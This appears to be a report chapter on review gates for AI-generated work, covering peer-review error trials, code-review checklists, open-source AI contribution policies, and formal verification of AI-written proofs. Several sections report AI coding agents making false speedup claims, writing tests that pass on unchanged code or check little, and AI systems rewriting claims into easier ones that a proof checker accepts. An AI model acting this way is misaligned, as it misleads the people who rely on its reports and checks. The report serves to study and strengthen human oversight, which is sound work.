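Erdős Problem 728 shows how hard it can be to tell which question was intended. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) explains in ordinary mathematical language a formal proof produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle together. Kevin Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, operated both systems. Sothanaphan describes Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system.

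The problem is to find how large the gap a+b−n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!. The factorial n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

Read literally, the problem is trivial. If n and a are both 10 and b is 1,000, the gap is 1,000 and both expressions equal 10!·1,000!, so one divides the other. Replacing 1,000 with a million gives a gap of a million. A model could submit this argument as a solution, and a reviewer who checked only the logic would have to agree with it, even though Erdős presumably did not intend the literal reading.

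Someone therefore has to add a condition that rules out the easy examples, and choosing it means judging what Erdős meant. Sothanaphan requires a and b each to stay below n by a fixed proportion, and describes this as only "one way" to exclude the easy examples. The theorem states that for any two positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, so the gap can exceed any fixed multiple of log n.

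Readers can still disagree about whether this fully answers the question, because the theorem gives no upper limit and some will take "how large" to mean "what is the maximum". The mathematician Terence Tao also observed that the result can be improved, because the same argument works for gaps up to about exp(c√log n), where c is a small constant. That grows much faster than log n.

The history of the problem favours a more generous reading. Erdős had already studied the stricter case, in which a!·b! must divide n! alone, and had shown that the gap can never exceed some fixed multiple of log n. It would have been natural for him to ask next whether the gap can exceed that limit under the looser condition, and the theorem shows that it can. A reviewer with an ambiguous question can often use the same approach, by finding out what the person who asked it already knew. If that person is still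 available, as the buyer of the sensor housing is, the reviewer can ask whether "last ten years" means that the housing doesn't crack or that the seal stays watertight.

Barreto's systems wrote the proof in Lean, so a program has checked every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check does not by itself establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new. To find out whether the Problem 728 result was new, a participant in the database's online forum searched the literature, and Tao found further related papers. The theorem appears to be new, but the proof's strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who afterwards extended his own methods to reach similar results. A reviewer could accept the claim that this is the first proof of the statement, but should probably send back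 a claim that the method is new.

### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

In ordinary peer review, nobody knows how many errors a paper contains, so nobody can measure what share the reviewers caught. Researchers at medical journals worked around this by putting known errors into papers.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made any difference to detection, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. According to the Peer Review Congress abstracts, no reviewer mentioned more than five weaknesses, and some mentioned none.

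Hiding the authors' names may have affected the verdicts, though. Reviewers who didn't know the names had half the odds of recommending rejection (the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.3 to 1.0). If that effect is real, reviewers can notice the same faults and still reach different decisions.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report a larger trial at the *BMJ*. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a face-to-face training course, a self-taught package or no training. During the study, they sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method.

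| Trial | Major errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

These averages are poor, but they may make the gate look somewhat worse than it is. A reviewer who finds one fatal error has little reason to list eight others, and one is enough to stop the paper. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, which undermines the whole comparison in a trial. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't, who also found fewer errors overall. That is the more worrying result for a gate, because well over half of the reviewers willing to let each paper through had not reported the flaw that should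 have stopped it.

Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about how the study relates to what is already known. This is consistent with the argument for a separate search for contrary evidence, since a person who reads only the manuscript has nothing to compare it with.

Training did very little to help reviewers find errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomised trials, but its evidence on error detection comes from just one, with 418 reviewers. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low. This appears to be the same trial as the *BMJ* one, in which case it isn't a second confirmation. Finding an extra half an error is worthwhile if the course is cheap, but trained reviewers still missed nearly two thirds of the errors.

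Longer education may do more than a short course. In another study in the 1997 abstracts, van Rooyen and colleagues looked at 286 pairs of reviews and found that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote reviews that were better by a quarter of a standard deviation. Being a professor or having refereed many papers made no detectable difference. Yet when Lebeau, Steinmann and Michael surveyed the editors of 119 clinical journals, those who replied rated subject expertise above expertise in research methods when they chose reviewers. For AI-derived content, this suggests that the most senior specialist available may be the wrong choice unless that person also understands research methods.

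Reviewers may also have missed errors partly because many review forms left out questions about method. In the same survey, 97% of editors rated rigorous method as a criterion for accepting papers, but only 33% of the journals' review forms covered study design, 42% covered statistics and 7% covered how the researchers had measured things.

Cochrane also reports that, in two trials covering 421 manuscripts, emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely the papers reported their work. Requiring reviewers to answer each question in writing before the gate opens is a stronger measure and still a sensible one, but these trials don't test it. They also measured completeness of reporting, which is different from correctness.

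These reviewers all read human-written medical papers, most likely alongside other work. A paid reviewer with one question, the data and a full day might catch far more. Errors in AI-derived content may also be easier or harder to see than the planted ones. Until someone runs a comparable trial on AI-derived content, an organisation would be unwise to assume that one expert reading will find most of the serious errors.

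### When two committees judge the same paper

If a review gate measured correctness reliably, two competent groups would usually reach the same verdict on the same paper. The NeurIPS conference has tested this twice. In 2014, its program chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) later reanalysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers submitted to the 2021 conference, without telling the committees that a second group was reviewing the same work. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%.

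The conference rejects most papers, so even two committees deciding at random would often agree. At an acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would disagree on 35.1% of papers. The real committees were about a third better than chance. A paper that one committee accepted had a 50.6% chance of being rejected by the other, so a rerun would have replaced about half the accepted papers. Discussion within a committee didn't remove the disagreement. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

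Some of these disagreements concerned papers near the borderline. The disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated a weak acceptance as compatible with a rejection, and a near-miss rejection as compatible with an ordinary acceptance. The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

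Cortes and Lawrence offer an explanation by modelling each reviewer's score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they corrected for strictness, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation (1.28 and 1.27 in the model's units). This split is unsurprising because the process asks reviewers about novelty as well as rigour.

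So the experiments are weaker evidence about scientific accuracy than they first appear. NeurIPS reviewers were choosing the best papers for a limited programme, and people can agree that a paper is correct while disagreeing about whether it is interesting. Only a small fraction of the 203 disagreements in 2021 seem to have involved definite errors. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless somebody found a fatal flaw. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected because of such flaws, and in two further cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Both committees could have missed other flaws.

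An accuracy gate can avoid much of this noise by leaving interest and importance out of the decision. Some will remain, because reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a known flaw is serious enough to block acceptance. In the two disputed cases at NeurIPS, the committees agreed on a joint set of conditions, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. Reviewers at a gate can likewise agree on specific edits as conditions for acceptance, unless the no-pass criteria already decide the case.

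Even if reviewers agreed completely, they could still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both select papers by the number of references. The committees would make the same decisions but would be no better at identifying good research. The planted-error trials avoid this problem because the researchers knew in advance what was wrong with each paper.

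## What does an engineering reviewer check before a design or code change is accepted?

The engineering reviewer looks beyond the claims in a proposal and asks whether the design or code would work safely in its real surroundings.

Nearly all the evidence on AI-derived content at this gate comes from software, where every proposed change leaves a record. It covers only this gate, not a complete four-gate system. The checks for physical designs come from older engineering practice, and trials with AI-drafted designs appear scarce.

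### The checklist

Few software teams seem to have written down what their reviewers should look for, and a reviewer without a list will tend to check whatever the author mentions. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it stood to benefit from a low figure.

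Suppose the sensor inside the housing sends one reading a minute over a mobile network. An AI system writes a change that makes the sensor store its readings during a network outage and send them afterwards. No reading must be lost in an outage of up to 24 hours. The reviewer can apply the same seven checks to this change and to the housing.

| Check | The code change | The housing |
|---|---|---|
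| Requirements | Does the sensor deliver every reading after a full 24 hours? | Will the housing protect the sensor outdoors for ten years? |
| Interfaces | Can the server recognise a reading that arrives twice? | What happens where the polymer meets the metal frame, the seal and the cable? |
| Operating limits | What happens when the memory fills up, or when every sensor reconnects at once? | How cold, hot and windy can it get? |
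| Failure modes | If the power fails while the sensor is saving a reading, does it restart properly? | If the wall cracks, does water drain away or reach the electronics? |
| Security | Does the sensor still check that it is talking to the right server? | Can a passer-by open the housing and plug something in? |
| Maintainability | Does the change reuse the existing code for sending data, or add a second version of it? | Can a technician on a ladder replace the seal? |
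| Undo | Can the previous version of the software read the stored data? | Does the old housing still fit the same bolt holes? |

A reviewer can answer some of these questions with arithmetic alone. If each stored reading takes 50 bytes and the sensor has 64 kilobytes of free memory, the memory fills after about 1,310 readings, or just under 22 hours. The change misses its requirement by about two hours, although it would pass an automated test that simulates a one-hour outage.

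Other questions concern parts of the system that don't appear in the change. After a day without a network, 10,000 sensors would hold about 13 million readings and all start sending them at once. The server might fail under the load, and the sensors would then keep retrying and prevent it from recovering. Making each sensor wait a random time would help, but a reviewer who reads only the changed lines has no reason to suggest it. Code reviewers are probably weakest at checking interfaces. According to Inc. Russia, 82% of respondents in the same survey said people still checked most or all AI-generated code by hand, but only 18% thought reviewers regularly had enough information to judge how a change affected the whole system's architecture.

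Engineers usually undo a software change by reinstalling the previous version. If the new version stores readings in a format that the old one can't read, reinstalling the old one would lose up to a day of the sensor's data. The reviewer should ask someone to test this on a spare sensor before release.

Undoing a change also gets harder once other work depends on it, which is a good reason to review each change before anyone builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agents built on their own earlier code without being told whether it was right. They completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Independent failures alone would produce a larger drop, since twenty requests with a 95% chance each would all succeed only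 36% of the time. More usefully, the experiment found that a request failed about twice as often when it started from broken code. Agents later repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. When the researchers reported each failure and allowed one repair, completion rose to 59%. The reports came from hidden tests, so the experiment supports checking early but doesn't show how well a human reviewer would do it.

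### When the polymer expands more than the frame

The housing's bolts pass through the polymer into an aluminium frame. Both materials shrink in the cold, but the polymer shrinks more, and the bolts prevent it from moving. The reviewer can estimate the mismatch as

ΔL = (α_polymer − α_metal) × L × ΔT

where α is the fraction by which a material expands per degree, L is the distance between the bolts, and ΔT is the change in temperature since assembly.

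Typical expansion coefficients would be 80 millionths per degree for the polymer and 23 millionths for aluminium. If the bolts are 200 millimetres apart and the housing is assembled at 20 °C, the polymer would shrink 0.46 millimetres more than the aluminium on a night at −20 °C. The bolts prevent this, so they stretch the polymer by about 0.23%. In a fairly stiff plastic, this produces a stress of about 5.5 megapascals, which could triple at the edge of a bolt hole. A new part with a strength of 60 megapascals would easily survive that, so a single night in a freezer would not reveal the problem. The part is at risk because the load returns every cold night while sunlight and moisture weaken the polymer.

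In summer, the polymer can instead become too long for the space between the bolts, by 0.46 millimetres if the sun heats the housing to 60 °C. A thin flange can bow to take up the extra length. Geometrically, its middle can rise by as much as 6 millimetres, enough to lift it off the seal.

A common remedy is to keep one round hole and turn the other into a slot, so that the polymer can slide. The slot needs at least half a millimetre of free travel in each direction, plus an allowance for manufacturing errors. The bolt must also be loose enough for the polymer to move. But a slot is a new opening, so the reviewer has to check again whether rain can get in.

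For all of this, the reviewer needs a drawing of the frame, not the polymer paper or the service-life calculation. The person who wrote the prompt may never have given the AI system a drawing, so the entry condition should require an assembly drawing. If the drafter can't supply one, the reviewer should return the proposal rather than guess what the frame looks like.

Physical designs are also harder to undo. Once the company has paid for a steel mould and shipped a thousand housings, going back means replacing them on a thousand masts. The reviewer can limit the damage by approving a pilot batch first and requiring the new housing to keep the old bolt pattern, so that technicians can refit the previous model.

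### Would maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

In open-source software, contributors submit a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Automated tests usually run first, and human review is useful mainly because passing those tests isn't enough.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-generated pull requests (METR, 2026). The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade agents' fixes to real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance would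 score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The review itself may also be unreliable, since the 68% baseline means these reviewers would have sent back nearly a third of the work their own projects had accepted.

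METR favoured the agents by telling maintainers to overlook missing tests, but put them at a disadvantage by not letting them respond to comments, as a human contributor normally could. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate could be quite different now.

More recent evidence comes from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to build. It grades a change on six criteria:

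- whether it solves the problem
- whether it breaks existing behaviour
- whether it passes the project's build and style checks
- whether its tests capture the intended behaviour
- whether it touches only what it needs to
- whether other developers can read and extend it

For each task, maintainers marked some criteria as "blockers", and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The six headings are a reasonable start for a code checklist, though a team would have to add items on security and on undoing the change.

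In one of Cognition's examples of a maintainability fault, the task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, so no test of current behaviour could reveal the fault. But if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

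At the June 2026 launch, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 on a revised version of the benchmark, according to LLM Reference, so models appear to be improving quickly. These figures are averages of weighted scores on deliberately hard tasks, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, and not acceptance rates. A language model grades some of the criteria, and no maintainer reads each submission.

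Real merges are weak evidence too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents claimed to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower, and nearly half altered its behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Most of the accompanying tests also passed on the old code. Reviewers can easily catch this by running the new tests on the old code, where at least one should fail. FrontierCode includes the same check. Tests can also miss the stated requirement in other ways or be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well.

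### LLVM's "human in the loop" and two alternatives

Reviewing code takes time even when the change is rejected, so open-source projects have started setting rules for what contributors must do before a maintainer looks at their AI-assisted work.

LLVM, a project that develops widely used compilers and related tools, lets contributors use any AI tool but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review all AI-generated code or text before asking others to review it. They remain the authors, are accountable for the whole contribution, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. They must also label contributions that contain substantial AI-generated content, for instance in the message that accompanies the change. LLVM says the label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of its code were AI-generated.

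LLVM's policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, as well as automated reviewers that publish comments nobody has checked. Contributors may not use AI to fix issues set aside for beginners, because those issues exist to teach people. The project has made one exception so far, for a bot that maintains some of its build files.

LLVM mainly considers whether a change is worth the effort of reviewing it, and calls a contribution "extractive" if it isn't. A maintainer can respond to an extractive contribution with a standard reply that asks the contributor to justify the change, and can later ask moderators to lock the discussion. The contributor can make the change smaller or more useful. LLVM cites as a good example a contribution that came with a machine-checked proof, which gave reviewers a strong reason to think the change was correct.

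Nobody can verify that contributors have read their own submissions. Asking them questions about the change is a better test than asking them to promise they read it, provided they don't paste the questions into an AI model. Contributors must read a change before submitting it, but a maintainer still has to review it.

QEMU, which makes software for emulating computers, blocked AI-assisted code. Kant (2025), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, a discussion of LLVM's draft, called QEMU's policy "much stricter" and noted that it provides for exceptions. QEMU has since considered relaxing the block, according to FeedBagel's *LLVM Project Proposes Human Oversight Policy for AI-Generated Code Contributions*. The rule is part of QEMU's guidance on code provenance, which concerns whether a contributor has the right to submit the code. A ban is a natural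 response to that concern but a poor way to prevent engineering faults, because it excludes careful AI-assisted work as well as careless work and relies on people admitting what they used. LLVM instead makes contributors responsible for copyright.

LLVM's own earlier draft offers a looser alternative. It's FOSS reports that the first proposal borrowed heavily from the policy of Fedora, a Linux distribution. An October 2025 version described LLVM's attitude to AI tools as "fundamentally liberal" and made contributors responsible for reviewing, testing and understanding what they submitted. After months of feedback, the drafters replaced general language about owning a contribution with explicit duties to review it first and answer questions. The first proposal was stricter with newcomers and would have limited them to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, but LLVM replaced that limit with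 advice to start small.

For a company, LLVM's version is probably the most useful of these because it gives the reviewer a definite rule to enforce and doesn't depend on detecting AI. Without such rules, reviewers can scrutinize the wrong changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source pull requests it studied, most of those written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

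### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. Accounts differ on how far AI was responsible and how Amazon responded.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story, describes an Amazon briefing note for an engineering meeting on 10 March. The note reported a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said that good practices and safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers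 would now need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

The Financial Times, which had seen both versions, reported that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). CNBC reported separately that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

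In a published denial, Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. But Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* later described the additional senior reviews as fact.

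Outsiders can't determine which account is right. The two directly contradict each other on the sign-off rule, but they conflict less than they seem to on the causes, because a change can be "AI-assisted" without containing any AI-written code. Amazon's statement covers a few outages within one week, whereas the note described a pattern over several months.

By Amazon's account, AI played a part in only one incident, in which a person acted on its faulty advice. A rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed that incident. Someone checking the wiki page's date at the source-fidelity gate might have caught the error. Amazon also blamed its systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have, which an engineering reviewer would raise under failure modes whether a person or an AI had proposed the change. It therefore seems better to require senior sign-off based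 on how much damage a change could do than on whether AI helped write it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, a 2.09-fold increase. Other changes at the company contributed to that rise, and the paper's more cautious estimate of the increase linked to AI is 1.46-fold.

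Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company covered the shortfall mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

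Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after. Such an approval leaves no evidence that the reviewer read the code, though they may have. Overloaded reviewers may well miss more faults.

Despite this, the usual quality measures hardly changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

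The merge rate can't show whether review is still catching faults, because it only records the reviewers' own decisions. The revert rate is more informative because it reflects problems found after merging, but it counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a year, of which 40 are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of those. The revert rate is 2%, and 20 faulty changes stay in the product. The next year it merges 2,000 changes, of which 160 are faulty, but fewer people now read the code and they notice and revert only a quarter of those. The revert rate is still 2%, but 120 of that year's faulty changes stay in the product.

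Developers also often repair a fault with a new change and leave the original change in place. At this company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. Some faults also take longer to appear than the study lasted, just as a housing that cracks after several hundred cold nights would have a low return rate in its first month.

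He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out harms that appear more slowly. That seems right. The company had all the conditions for review to get worse unnoticed, but that isn't evidence that it did.

They recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer read. Some open-source projects already seem to make such choices informally. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Later reviewers rely on tests, which look harmless only because users never run them. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) classified 86,156 changes by coding agents to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks on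 the result or none at all. Skipping review of tests therefore creates more work than it saves.

### How do AI laboratories review their own code?

AI laboratories write much of their own software with AI, but they appear to have said more publicly about how much of it AI writes than about who reviews it. According to Verdict's *Is ‘nearly right’ AI generated code becoming an enterprise business risk?*, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. That figure does not show whether people read the code or how carefully.

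Pull request records give a partial answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and counts a change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author left a formal review. About 80% of changes without traces of AI were reviewed throughout the period. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears once the analysis weights contributors, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

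The study classes some of the contributors with the strongest signs of automation as "fleet operators". The share of their work that was reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% if the analysis follows the same active repositories throughout. These figures measure whether a review took place, not how thorough it was. They also miss AI use that left no trace, and they combine many organisations, so they don't show the practice of any one laboratory.

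Thorough review is harder now that one person can submit so much code. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 merged pull requests from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The models' estimates may be well off, but if they are roughly right, a colleague applying all seven checks to one of those days' work could easily need longer than the contributor took to produce it.

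## What does verification establish, and what must a person still decide?

The verification reviewer decides whether the checks behind a claim, such as a machine-checked proof, a rerun of an analysis or a test in an oven, support the claim as worded. Software does many of these checks more reliably than a person could, but an AI system often writes what the software checks.

The evidence on this gate comes mainly from mathematics and consists of worked cases and one proposed procedure. None of it comes from a complete four-gate system, and no trial appears to have measured how many faults a verification reviewer finds.

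### The two gaps in a check

In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) distinguish the claim, the artefact and the verdict in any check. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what somebody runs, such as a formal theorem, a script or a simulation model. The verdict is the tool's output, for instance "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". There is a gap between the claim and the artefact, and another between the artefact and the verdict.

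A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact it checks. If the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But, as with Erdős Problem 728, someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one the author had in mind. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a one-word example. Suppose a text states that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and an AI system translates "odd" as "prime". Both statements are true, so Lean can accept a proof of the translated one, even though it isn't about odd numbers.

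Other tools have the same limit, as a list by Eigner and colleagues shows:

| Kind of tool | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the author's claim |
| Symbolic algebra | The identity holds under the stated assumptions | Whether it holds in general, if the code tried only some cases |
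| Numerical computation | The numbers are right within a stated tolerance | Cases close to the tolerance, and mistakes in setting up the problem |
| Statistical software | The results are right for the data and model supplied | Whether the paper describes the same data, model and test |
| Physical simulation | The solution fits the simplified model in the computer | Whether the model and its settings are the stated ones |

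AI systems usually produce Lean proofs by drafting a translation and revising it until Lean accepts it. This makes a mismatch between the author's claim and the Lean code more likely, because nothing in the process rewards keeping the author's meaning.

Adding more tools doesn't establish that the right claim was checked. If an AI system misreads a claim and writes the same misreading for three tools, all three may pass it. Their agreement is evidence that the verdict is correct for the artefact they checked, provided the tools work in different ways.

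A project at Meta suggests that translation at scale can go badly wrong. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing a library of 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. The project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but one user couldn't find any without a fatal error. Another reported that, in algebraic geometry, the project seemed to have proved only what Lean's standard library already contained. These comments come from an online discussion, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. Meta's team had checked the translations for meaning as well as for acceptance by Lean, but other AI systems did most of that checking.

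People can do the translation instead. Jiang and colleagues note that experts put the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language before the AI systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted them. This is practical for six short problems, but probably not for 26 textbooks.

### Statement fidelity and argument fidelity

An artefact has statement fidelity if it establishes the author's claim with the same objects, assumptions, conclusion and numbers. It must also keep words such as "every" and "some" in the same order, because "every sensor has a housing that fits it" is a much weaker claim than "some housing fits every sensor". It must preserve what the claim presupposes, so anything the claim names has to exist. In a statistical analysis, the details to match include the population, the test, the error rate and any correction for multiple comparisons.

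An artefact has argument fidelity if it also reaches the conclusion by the author's route. Bastounis and colleagues show the difference with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. The model returned a proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The Lean version therefore has statement fidelity but not argument fidelity. Anyone who wants to know whether the inequality holds now has an answer, but an author who took the pass as approval of their own proof would be mistaken.

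The kind of fidelity the reviewer needs depends on the purpose of the sign-off. An engineer who uses the inequality in a calculation needs only the statement to be right. A journal that prints the written proof needs the proof to be right too, as does a team that plans to reuse its intermediate steps.

### A procedure for finding mismatches

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for catching such mismatches, in which a person makes decisions at four points:

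| Point | When | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Before any tool runs | What the claims are, what counts as success, and which readings the software must not choose by itself |
| H2 | After the tools have run | Whether the software read each ambiguous claim as the author meant it |
| H3 | After the audit | What to do about each mismatch |
| H4 | At the end | Whether to accept the verdicts, what to change in the paper, and how to settle unclear entries in the record of who decided what |

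The software freezes the list of claims before it runs any tool, so nothing can replace a hard claim with an easier one after a failure. It resolves small ambiguities using published default rules, such as counting 0 as a natural number. If one reading of a claim could be true while another is false, it splits the claim and tests both readings.

The AI system then writes a separate artefact for each tool, always from the frozen wording, because translating one tool's code into another's language would carry over any misreading.

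Next, the system translates each artefact literally back into ordinary language. For a script that tries an identity on a single pair of numbers, the result might be "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only". A reader who doesn't know the programming language can compare this with a claim about all numbers. The back-translation may also contain mistakes, so a good match suggests that the artefact is faithful but doesn't prove it.

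An auditor, which may be another AI system, then compares the frozen claims with the final artefacts. The auditor also sees the source, but not the reasoning of whoever built the artefacts. Part of the audit is mechanical. For example, the auditor searches Lean code for "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

The auditor also runs perturbation tests, changing one assumption, constant or piece of data and repeating the check. If the claim depends on that item but the check still passes, the check never used it. For the polynomial above, the auditor could delete the condition that x is at least −1. Without it, the inequality is false because p(−2) = −9, so a check that still passed would be testing something else.

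The auditor grades each mismatch by severity. A mismatch is critical if the statement has changed or a report of success would be false. In that case, the audit stops until a person decides what to do. It is major if a number differs, a claim has gone unchecked or a report misstates what the checks covered. It is minor if only the notation differs and nobody has yet proved the two forms equivalent.

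Each claim then receives one of five verdicts, listed here from worst to best:

- Statement changed: the artefact establishes something other than the claim.
- Undecided: nobody can establish whether the artefact matches the claim, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous.
- Not proven: a faithful attempt failed, and the auditor lists what is missing.
- Proof changed: the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's.
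- Faithful: the checks found no difference.

If several verdicts apply, the claim gets the worst one. "Statement changed" is worse than "not proven" because readers would mistake the result for an answer to the author's question, whereas an admitted failure would not mislead them.

At H3, the person can ask for another faithful attempt, accept the mismatch and label it, approve a new version of the claim, or stop with a negative verdict. A person can't read every artefact when hundreds of results arrive together, so Eigner and colleagues suggest starting with split claims, incomplete back-translations, disagreements between tools, and critical mismatches. They concede that a claim misread the same way for every tool will appear correct, and that only someone who knows what the author meant will notice the error.

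### Is the largest value of x·e^(−x) 0.37?

On 21 October 2026, Eigner and colleagues ran the tool stage of their procedure on two short claims: that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and that the largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37.

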